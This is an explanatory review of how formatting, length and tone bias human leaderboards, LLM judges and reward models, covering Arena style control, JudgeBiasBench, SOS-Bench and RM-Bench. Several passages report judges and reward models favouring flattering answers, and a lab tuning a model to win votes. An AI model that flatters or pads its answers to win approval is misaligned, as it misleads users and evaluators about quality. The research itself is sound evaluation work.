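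In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues refitted the model with emojis and tone added (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). The length coefficient was 0.238, so if two equally strong models write answers that differ only in length, and model A's answer is one unit ahead on the length feature, A wins with probability $\sigma(0.238)$, or 56%. The header coefficient was 0.029, so a one-unit lead on headers gives A a 51% chance.

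| Feature | 2024, all four features | 2024, markdown only | 2025, with emojis and tone | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included | 0.238 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 | 50.5% |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 | 50.3% |
| Emojis | not included | not included | −0.004 | 49.9% |

The size of one unit depends on what LMSYS means by "normalize", which it doesn't define. Normalising usually means dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies from vote to vote, and LMSYS does say that the coefficients need normalising before they can be compared. One unit would then be one standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the length ratio were a third, an answer twice as long as its rival would lead by one unit and win 56% of the time. Without rescaling,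 the same answer would lead by a third of a unit and win 52% of the time.

Even on the first reading, markdown has little effect on Arena votes once the regression controls for length. An answer one unit ahead on headers, lists and bold text together would win 51.6% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the list coefficient was more than three times as large, because longer answers contain more lists and the coefficient picked up the effect of length. LMSYS calls length the dominant factor and the markdown effects second order.

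This seems to contradict Movva and colleagues, whose Arena analysis held word count constant and still linked markdown-style formatting to a win rate 19 points higher, but the two numbers measure different things. The 19-point figure is for a cluster of headings, lists and bold text that an answer either shows strongly or doesn't, while each of Arena's coefficients is for a graded change in one count. Arena's regression also gives every model its own strength, $\beta$. If a good model always writes in heavy markdown, its wins raise its $\beta$, and $\gamma$ depends mostly on votes in which a model's formatting was unusual for it. The Arena coefficients are also averages over all kinds of prompts, so opposite preferences on different tasks can cancel out.

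### Rank changes in 2024

The changes in the first style-controlled ranking show how far a modest stylistic preference can move a leaderboard, although the models in it are now outdated.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
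| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May API version) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small, inexpensive models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users found hard to believe. LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o mini was so good. With style controlled, the two small models fell below most of the frontier models. On Arena's harder prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh, a larger drop than on the overall list, and Grok-2 mini fell from fifth to thirteenth, a smaller drop than on the overall list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first on those prompts. LMSYS also writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth on the overall list with both controls on.

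The markdown coefficients are small, but adding markdown to the length control moved Grok-2 mini down three more places and Claude 3 Opus up four. On an Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a coefficient of 0.238 corresponds to about 41 points per unit, and the three markdown coefficients together correspond to about 11. An 11-point difference matters very little to a user choosing between two answers, but it can separate several models on a leaderboard where scores are close together.

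### Tone, emojis and Llama 4 Maverick

For their 2025 version, Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to grade the tone of the chatbot's replies in each conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and neutral tone −0.026. The coefficient for emojis was practically zero, which fits the near-even counts Zhang and colleagues found.

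The unadjusted win rates suggest a much larger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. But Chen and colleagues note that recent models are more expressive than earlier ones, so a cheerful answer is also more likely to come from a newer, better model, and the raw win rates mix the effects of tone and model quality. Oddly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65%. Chen and colleagues suggest that these wins came from users who asked the chatbot to insult them ("Roast me") and voted for answers that did it well. If so, the users were rewarding answers for following instructions, and a regression that treats tone as purely stylistic would misrepresent their votes.

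Controlling for tone and emojis as well as length and markdown moved Claude 3.7 up noticeably, and moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick down. Maverick was already the subject of a dispute because the version Meta had submitted to Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", differed from the one it released to the public. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results, added the public version of Maverick to the site, and changed its policies.

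The experimental model's fall under style and sentiment control suggests that some of its score came from features included in the regression, but the regression may have missed others. Tuning a model on people's votes reinforces whatever wins votes, including habits that nobody has thought to count, such as a way of making jokes. The advantage from those habits stays in $\beta$.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers privately tested models on Arena without disclosing it and published scores selectively. It also reports that makers of proprietary models had much more access to Arena data than makers of open ones, which helped them overfit to the leaderboard. Some of Arena's later rules address these complaints. Its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. Since September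 2025, if a model first competed anonymously, Arena has also marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release.

### Two other corrections

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, also from GPT-4. Its length-controlled version makes the same kind of correction as Arena but scales length differently. LMSYS gives the term as

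$$\tanh\left(\frac{f^A - f^B}{\operatorname{sd}(f^A - f^B)}\right)$$

where sd is the standard deviation and tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. Suppose the standard deviation is 200 tokens. A lead of 20 tokens then counts as 0.10, whether the answers have 20 and 40 tokens or 500 and 520. A lead of 400 counts as 0.96 and a lead of 800 as 1.00, so beyond a certain point extra length makes no further difference. The term covers length alone, and adjusts for lists or bold text only so far as they come with longer answers.

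The two corrections also have different justifications. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as a stand-in for human readers, so if GPT-4 favours longer answers more than people do, removing the excess brings the benchmark closer to what it is supposed to measure. Arena's voters are the human readers themselves, so removing the effect of their preference for length moves the ranking away from what they said they preferred. The only reason to do that is a belief that they would choose differently with more time or care.

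Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also draws on real users, who chat with a model of their choice. Occasionally the site shows a second model's answer next to the first and asks which is better. Most users vote only a few times, and most of their prompts are conversational; coding makes up 12.4%. Their choices depended heavily on length. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These raw rates don't adjust for which model wrote each answer, and some models are both verbose and good.

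Scale AI controls for differences in token count, markdown elements and loading time. It uses raw differences, whereas Arena uses proportional ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both write unusually long answers, and adjusting for length alone moved Pro from first to fourth and Flash from fifth to tenth. With all three controls on, GPT-5 Chat replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top.

The markdown control had its clearest effect on OpenAI's o3. Scale's site displays markdown as formatted text, but o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini often returned plain text, which Scale chose to show unchanged. Both ranked low. Adjusting for markdown alone lifted o3 from ninth place to fifth and raised o4-mini's score without changing its rank. This comes close to a natural experiment on what a capable model loses by not formatting its answers, though Scale can't rule out that users disliked something else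 about the two models. With all the controls on, o3 was ninth again, because the adjustments for length and loading time offset the gain.

### Does the adjustment remove real quality?

Scale's third control, loading time, may penalise models for giving better answers. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale suggests that they take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But a model that thinks longer may also give a better answer, and in Scale's own data the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on hard prompts. If so, part of the loading-time coefficient measures quality, and the control subtracts it. When Scale controlled for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from second place to seventh. Scale acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the link between loading time and preference.

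Length has the same problem. Suppose two models are equally good except that one sometimes adds a worked example. Each example makes the answer one unit longer, and users find it so useful that the answer wins 56% of the time instead of 50%. The regression will give a length coefficient of about 0.24, attribute the extra wins to length, and rate the models as equal. If the extra text were instead padding that users liked only because it looked thorough, the votes and the coefficient would be the same, so collecting more votes of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases.

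LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that the correlation between length and real quality may confound it. It gives the example of an answer to a reasoning question that is both longer and better because it shows the steps. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and markdown to settle the matter. Chen and colleagues repeated the caveat in 2025 and added that a positive tone may also go along with better answers. LMSYS presented the style-controlled ranking alongside the original ranking so that people could see the effects of style and substance separately.

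When Bharadwaj and colleagues edited answers to add length without adding information, most people preferred the shorter answer. If Arena users are like those workers, the positive length coefficient can't come mainly from a preference for padding, and a good part of it must reflect content. Arena users may well be more hurried than paid workers who have to justify each choice, so the comparison isn't decisive. But it suggests that controlling for length removes some of the effect of quality along with that of style, and that a model's true standing is probably somewhere between its ranks with and without the control. The case for controlling for markdown is a little stronger, since a heading or a pair of asterisks adds hardly any information. However, the regression makes the same adjustment for a numbered list in a recipe as for one in a condolence message, even though the list is more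 useful in the recipe.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena still uses style control. Its *FAQ* says that the Bradley-Terry model is easy to extend with additional features, "which we use for style control", and the open-source package that computes the rankings, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, includes a style-control extension. Arena also publishes its style-controlled text scores as data. Hugging Face user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the data lacked Gemini Flash 3.5, which Arena first listed in May 2026, and a maintainer added it.

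Style control appears to be the default for text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) doesn't say so directly, but in August 2025 it announced an exception for the leaderboard of models that search the web. Style affected those votes differently, so Arena set that leaderboard to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" while it studied them. The exception makes sense only if style control was the default for other leaderboards. It also confirms that one set of style coefficients doesn't suit every kind of question. Arena is less clear about whether the current text ranking includes the 2025 tone and emoji features or only the original four.

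In May 2026 Arena used the same technique on two biases unrelated to formatting. It had begun turning a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons between two models. When voting on these comparisons, users favoured the answer on the left and the model from the same company as the earlier replies. Arena added one term for each bias to the regressions for text, images, search and documents. In June it opened a leaderboard for AI agents that relies less on votes and more on what users do, such as whether they download the file an agent made or ask it to try again. Formatting may still influence those decisions, but a user who has to work with the file is more likely to notice its faults.

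## Do LLM judges favour formatted answers more than people do?

Most LLM judges tested so far favour formatted answers, some overwhelmingly. Whether they do so more than people depends on which people they are compared with, since readers in one experiment clearly preferred lists and readers in another showed almost no preference. Judges and people differ more clearly on length, because people tend to reject padding that many judges accept.

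### GPT-4 Turbo in 2024

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge their pairs of answers, in which one answer had a single feature that the other lacked. The model's results are now a historical baseline.

| Feature | Preferred the version with it | Tie | Preferred the version without it | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 80% | 19% | 1% | 89.5% |
| Opening such as "Sure" | 78% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 88.75% |
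| Links | 74.5% | 25.5% | 0% | 87.25% |
| Emojis | 73.5% | 26.5% | 0% | 86.75% |
| Exclamation marks | 62.5% | 36% | 1.5% | 80.5% |
| Lists | 44.5% | 53% | 2.5% | 75.75% |

GPT-4 Turbo almost never preferred the plain version. For any one feature, it did so on at most five of 200 pairs. Lists have the lowest win rate only because the judge called more than half of those pairs a tie, and when it did pick a winner, it picked the list 95% of the time. (The wins and ties for lists actually give a win rate of 71%, not the 75.75% in the paper's main results.)

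Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting reversed a verdict. In one, a user asked how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers gave about 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more formal notation. It switched to the other answer after the researchers bolded labels in it. In the second example, the reformatted answer won even though it had lost some of its text. Because the examples were hand-picked, they can't show how often formatting reverses a verdict.

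### Five judges from 2025

Soumik, whose paper appeared in April 2026, tested five judges between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer to each of 50 questions, ten from each of five subjects, in both markdown and plain prose. The table gives each judge's signed bias score for markdown, averaged over both presentation orders.

| Judge | All questions | Mathematics | Coding | Facts | Following instructions | Creative writing |
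|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

On the same scale, Soumik's two human annotators scored +0.13. GPT-4o's score is close to that, and the other four judges' scores are well above it. GPT-4o favoured markdown for facts and disfavoured it for creative writing, and the two preferences nearly cancel in its overall score. People's preferences may vary by subject in the same way, but Soumik doesn't break down the human choices by subject. Each subject score is based on only ten questions, so small differences within the table mean little.

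Another weakness of the dataset is that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both versions of every answer. The two Gemini judges have the highest scores, and they may be responding partly to markdown that looks like their own.

Soumik measured the position bias of at most 0.04 on pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Order mattered more on ordinary pairs. Soumik ran the judges on 400 comparisons in both orders and recorded a tie wherever the two verdicts disagreed. This raised ties from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o.

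This problem doesn't affect the averaged style scores in the table, but it may affect the direct comparison with people. On the 30 pairs that the annotators read, Llama chose markdown 73% of the time and prose 3%, a score of +0.70. Its score on the full set, shown in both orders, was +0.40. If the judges saw those 30 pairs with markdown first, as in the original dataset, order could explain part of the apparent gap between judges and people.

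Bharadwaj and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a different set of readers. Most of these readers preferred the more structured answer, and the judges differed from them most on length and vagueness, and less on structure. The judges also chose flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A judge that nearly always picks the list therefore looks badly biased when compared with Soumik's annotators, but much less biased when compared with these readers.

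### Padding

The workers in that study mostly disliked added length, but Soumik's judges were split. On his 50 pairs of padded and unpadded answers, which averaged 178 and 64 words, Llama scored +0.44 for the longer answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With 50 pairs, a score can be off by up to 0.28 in either direction, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could be chance.

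One of the four main claims in the paper's summary is that judges prefer conciseness, with negative scores "across all models", but three of these five scores are clearly positive. The claim is probably left over from an earlier analysis, which identified the longer answer by its position. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer in that position was the shorter one.

Soumik didn't show the padded pairs to people. Majority votes in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that individual workers chose the longer answer about 39% of the time, which would give them a signed score of −0.22. Even Claude would then be slightly more tolerant of padding than those workers, though the two studies used different texts.

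### What moves a judge's verdict?

A judge usually works from a list of criteria, and accuracy is normally among them. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined how judges weigh such criteria. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with answers from an early version of GPT-4. They changed the instructions so that the judge first compared the two answers on five criteria and then gave an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the models' scores on each criterion had these correlations with their overall scores:

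| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, but the correlations alone don't establish this. The models ranged from versions of GPT-4 down to the tiny OPT-125m, which is weak enough to do badly on most criteria. The judge also gave all its scores in a single reply, so its general impression of an answer may have influenced each score (a halo effect).

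The appendix contains a factor analysis that helps to test this idea. It looks for a few hidden factors that could account for 12,000 individual judgements by GPT-4o, and it gives each criterion a loading, or strength of connection, on each factor. Correctness, completeness and style all load at about 0.8 on the same factor. Multiplying the loadings of two criteria and adding up the products gives the correlation that the analysis implies between them:

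$$\operatorname{corr}(\text{style}, \text{correctness}) \approx 0.805 \times 0.809 + 0.332 \times 0.574 - 0.327 \times 0.103 \approx 0.81$$

GPT-4o rarely gave an answer a high mark for style and a low one for correctness. Answers with better style may well tend to be more correct, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern.

The wording of the style criterion is better evidence of a halo effect. The criterion penalised formulaic writing "such as unnecessary or long lists, generic introductions, and pat summaries". The highest-scoring model in the editing experiment was a small fine-tuned version of Llama 3, and its sample answer in the paper begins "What a fantastic idea!", has five headed sections made up largely of lists, and ends with a summary. A judge that applied the criterion would have given this answer a poor style score. Yet style scores correlated almost perfectly with overall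 scores, so the model must have done well on style. The style scores probably reflect something close to general approval. This weakens the claim that style drives the verdict, but it doesn't rule out format bias, because the judges approved of heavily formatted answers that they had been instructed to mark down.

Feuer and colleagues also edited this model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The model's score fell by 8% when they made the vocabulary repetitive, 13% when they changed one important fact in each answer, 63% when they shortened the answers, and 96% when they made them sarcastic. These are relative drops, so a win rate of 40% would fall to about 35% after the factual errors, 15% after the shortening and below 2% after the sarcasm.

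These edits differed greatly in size. The sample factual error changed only one bullet point in a long answer, from advice to format data consistently to advice to format it inconsistently. The sarcastic version mocked the user throughout. The instructions for shortening included removing "helpful tips", so the short answers may have lost useful content as well as padding. The results show that a judge may penalise a single false statement very little, even when instructed to check correctness. Finding out how a judge weighs errors against style when the edits are equally large would require a further test, using answers with one, three or ten mistakes.

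Surface features don't always help an answer. When Feuer and colleagues added genuine but loosely relevant references to a model's answers, the model's score fell by 49%, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary. GPT-4 Turbo favoured answers with links in the pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested, but those links were part of the original answers. Adding material that wasn't written for the answer may have a very different effect.

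To compare with LLM judges' scores, Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks with known correct answers, covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Training one model with DPO raised the LLM judge's score for it on Arena-Hard-Auto from 18.0 to 40.8. On SOS-Bench, its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9, its instruction-following score barely changed, and its world-knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The judge's score rose far more than any of these, but SOS-Bench can't measure how much of that rise came from formatting.

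Rankings from human votes seem to agree somewhat better with tests that have known answers than rankings from an LLM judge do. Across eight strong models, Arena's human rankings correlated at 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM, two collections of such tests. The LLM-judged rankings from Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.51 and 0.40. Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if LLM judges gave more weight to presentation than people do.

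### Formatting the worse answer

A liking for format does the most damage when it makes a judge choose the worse answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench to measure how often this happens. For the formatting test, which they call "beauty bias", they took pairs that people had already ranked. Gemini 2.0 Flash then removed attractive formatting from the better answer and added it to the worse one. The score is a flip rate:

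$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{pairs the judge got right before the edit and wrong after it}}{\text{pairs the judge got right before the edit}}$$

A separate test makes the worse answer longer instead.

| Judge | Kind | Formatting flips | Length flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | general-purpose | 12.2% | 13.0% |
| o4-mini | general-purpose | 13.7% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general-purpose | 17.6% | 22.5% |
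| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general-purpose | 22.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | general-purpose | 22.4% | 41.2% |
| JudgeLM-7B | trained as a judge | 35.9% | 59.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | general-purpose | 41.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | general-purpose | 42.2% | 36.2% |
| Selene-1-Mini | trained as a judge | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| Prometheus-7B | trained as a judge | 53.2% | 51.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | trained as a judge | 61.9% | 73.8% |

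Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models resist bias better than models trained specifically as judges, and that reasoning before a verdict helps. The advantage of general-purpose models partly reflects size, since all four specialised judges are small and Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, does no better than some of them. The formatting results don't support the conclusion about reasoning well. Kimi K2 has the lowest formatting flip rate, though Zhou and colleagues don't class it as a reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they class as one, is level with the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

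A judge can change its verdict on a close pair almost at random, so some of the flips aren't caused by bias. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 and from wrong to right on 118, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%.

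In other cases the edit changed which answer was better. Two annotators checked 16 of the formatting pairs and found that the original ranking no longer held in two. That rate is about as high as the flip rates of Kimi K2 and o4-mini, so a good share of the best judges' formatting flips could be correct verdicts, though 16 pairs are too few to establish this.

The benchmark's filtering may hide bias. Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking still matched the human ranking after the edit, which left 304 of 500 formatting pairs. This removed pairs where the edit had reversed the true ranking, but also any pairs where the new formatting had led Gemini to rank them wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured markdown more than any other judge in Soumik's test, so the remaining pairs are probably easier than average for judges with similar preferences.

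JudgeBiasBench appeared in March 2026, but its strongest judges, like those in Soumik's test, are from 2025, so neither test covers the leading models of late 2026. The JudgeBiasBench results suggest improvement between its two generations of judges. The rate at which formatting flipped a verdict fell from 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to between 12% and 22% for the large newer models.

### Rubrics, reasoning and order swaps

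Several remedies change only how a developer uses the judge. Soumik compared a plain prompt with four of them in detail:

- **Order swap:** the judge compares each pair twice, in both orders, and the result is a tie if the verdicts disagree.
- **Rubric:** the judge scores both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning.
- **Reasoning first:** the judge writes a step-by-step analysis before its verdict.
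- **Combined:** the judge uses the rubric and the analysis together, in both orders.

He measured how often each judge matched human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
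| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The combined method raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both gains remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With it, Flash, which costs about a tenth of a cent per verdict, outperformed every more expensive setup. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed, though the sample could not reliably detect gains smaller than about four or five points.

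Improving a judge's agreement with people did not necessarily reduce its style bias. With the combined method, Claude's style score rose from +0.68 to +0.73, even though its agreement with people improved more than any other judge's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score went from +0.76 to +0.74 and Llama's from +0.40 to +0.35. Swapping the order of the answers changed style scores by no more than 0.06, as expected, since a judge that favours markdown will pick it in either position. Having the judge reason first had the largest effect, lowering Claude's score to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to +0.60, but both were still far above the score for Soumik's annotators.

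Some of the gain in agreement is related to ties. People called 97 of the 400 comparisons a tie, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with the plain prompt did so only 17 times, so it must have disagreed with people on at least 80 pairs. The combined method raised its number of ties to 65. Claude declared 98 ties with the plain prompt, nearly the human total, but evidently often on pairs that people did not call ties. The combined method cut them to 50. GPT-4o's ties rose from 14 to 83 with almost no gain in agreement, so extra ties help only on pairs that people also called ties.

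Soumik's results on LLMBar bear more directly on style, because each LLMBar pair contains one clearly better answer and one that is only superficially appealing. Reasoning before giving a verdict raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%, with smaller gains for GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Swapping the order of the answers lowered accuracy for every judge, by 11 points for GPT-4o, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties.

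However, reasoning first increased the preference for padded answers in four of the five judges and left it unchanged in Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's preference rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may make the longer answer seem more thorough. A developer who has a judge reason first to reduce its preference for markdown may therefore increase its preference for longer answers.

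The evidence for rubrics is mixed. Soumik found that using one did not significantly improve agreement. Zhang and colleagues noticed that format preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four qualities separately, including truthfulness and helpfulness. The answers GPT-4 preferred there were 13% longer than those it rejected, compared with 36% in AlpacaEval, where it gave only a general preference. But the two datasets contain different prompts and answers, which could explain the difference. Feuer and colleagues also gave their judges detailed criteria, but the judges still seem to have scored most of them by general impression.

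### Stripping the markdown or retraining the judge

Soumik recommends that developers either put both answers into the same format before judging or tell the judge to ignore formatting, but he tested neither method. Removing bold text and headings is easy, but turning lists into prose can alter the content. Stripping formatting also removes any that the user asked for, such as a table, so the judge can't tell which answer provided it. Stripping is therefore better suited to comparisons where layout shouldn't matter than to general tests of chat quality.

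Instructions alone are probably a weak remedy. Feuer and colleagues told their judge not to favour longer responses, and shortened answers still lost 63% of their score. They didn't test the shortened answers without that instruction, so the instruction may have helped somewhat.

Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, less biased. They rewarded it for choosing correct answers over wrong ones that GPT-4o had written to appeal to a particular bias, such as a preference for attractive formatting. Its average flip rate across all twelve biases fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the biased examples lowered it only to 20.7%.

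The accuracy figures suggest that this training also made the judge overcorrect, penalising features that are harmless or useful. The retrained judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and on 77.4% of the pairs after the researchers had added the biases. A judge that ignored formatting and the other added features would score about the same on both. In the training data, features such as attractive formatting and a confident tone had been added to wrong answers, so the judge could learn to treat them as signs of a bad answer, and that habit would help it on most of the benchmark's tests. The retrained judge also scored slightly lower, by 0.7 to 3.7 points, on four general benchmarks than the version trained without biased examples. To detect overcorrection directly, the benchmark would need pairs in which the better answer is the formatted one.

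## Do reward models reward format, and have newer ones improved?

Most open reward models from 2024 gave higher scores to bold text and lists, and in one of the best, an elaborate style counted for about as much as a correct answer. The best models of 2025 usually score the correct answer higher even when it is plainer, mainly because they detect errors better. Style still raises their scores somewhat. On length, though, several newer models have the opposite bias and mark down correct maths solutions for being long-winded.

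### Six open models in 2024

Zhang and colleagues gave six open models the same kind of paired edits they had given GPT-4 Turbo. Each figure is the win rate, in per cent, of the version with the feature.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
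| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

FsfairX and OffsetBias are ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models. ArmoRM scores several qualities separately and combines them, while Skywork-Critic and Pairwise-model compare two answers directly. Zephyr is a chat model trained with DPO, and its scores come from the DPO formula.

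Four of the six models preferred bold text at least 95% of the time. Their preferences on emojis varied much more. Skywork-Critic chose the version with emojis 97% of the time, and FsfairX chose it 15% of the time. Training a policy with Skywork-Critic would therefore push it to add emojis, while training it with FsfairX would push it to drop them. Zhang and colleagues list emojis and exclamation marks as the exceptions to FsfairX's biases, but they count only preferences in favour of a feature. By their own 50% standard, a score of 15% is a strong bias against emojis. ArmoRM, which they credit with less format bias, showed no preference for or against lists but chose the version with links only 27% of the time.

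OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers trained further to remove several other faults. The extra training lowered the preference for bold from 95.5% to 77.5%, but raised the preference for lists from 68.5% to 84% and turned a mild preference for openings such as "Sure" into a preference against them. The average distance from 50% across the six features fell only from 24 points to 21.

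### Agreement with readers

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared four reward models with people on five features. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork AI's 2024 preference data.

| Feature | Reward models' skew rate | Readers' skew rate | Miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 15% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below the readers' | about 50% | about 41% |
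| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | between 26% and 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | above 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | above 50% |

(The range for length follows from the other figures. The rate can't be smaller than the gap between the two skew rates, and the average over all five features was 39.4%.)

The reward models come closest to the readers on structure, which both favored. On jargon, the reward models' skew rate of 47.5% makes them look unbiased, but this is misleading because readers preferred the plainer wording in most pairs. The reward models disagreed with the readers on at least half the pairs, no better than a coin toss. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but often in different pairs.

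The vagueness result is less secure than the others. Three of the paper's authors judged answers to questions about language-processing research, and they regarded a preference for vague answers to such questions as a clear flaw. In the paper's example, the specific answer is in paragraphs and the vague one is mostly eight labelled points, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure.

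### Correct answers against elaborate ones

These tests don't show whether a preference for style leads a reward model to choose a wrong answer, but *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which it does. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised its score to 4.66, above the correct one.

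Their benchmark, RM-Bench, makes this comparison on 1,327 questions in chat, maths, code and safety. Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer, mostly written by GPT-4o. For maths and code, the researchers sampled several solutions and used an automatic check to find a correct one and an incorrect one. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors, which human annotators verified. GPT-4o then produced three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one in markdown. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question.

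| | Wrong answer is short | Wrong answer is detailed | Wrong answer is detailed, with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer is short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer is detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer is detailed, with markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The overall score averages all nine and, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, weights the four subjects equally, however many questions each contains. A reward model that rewarded only style would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, while one that rewarded only correctness would get the same score on all three.

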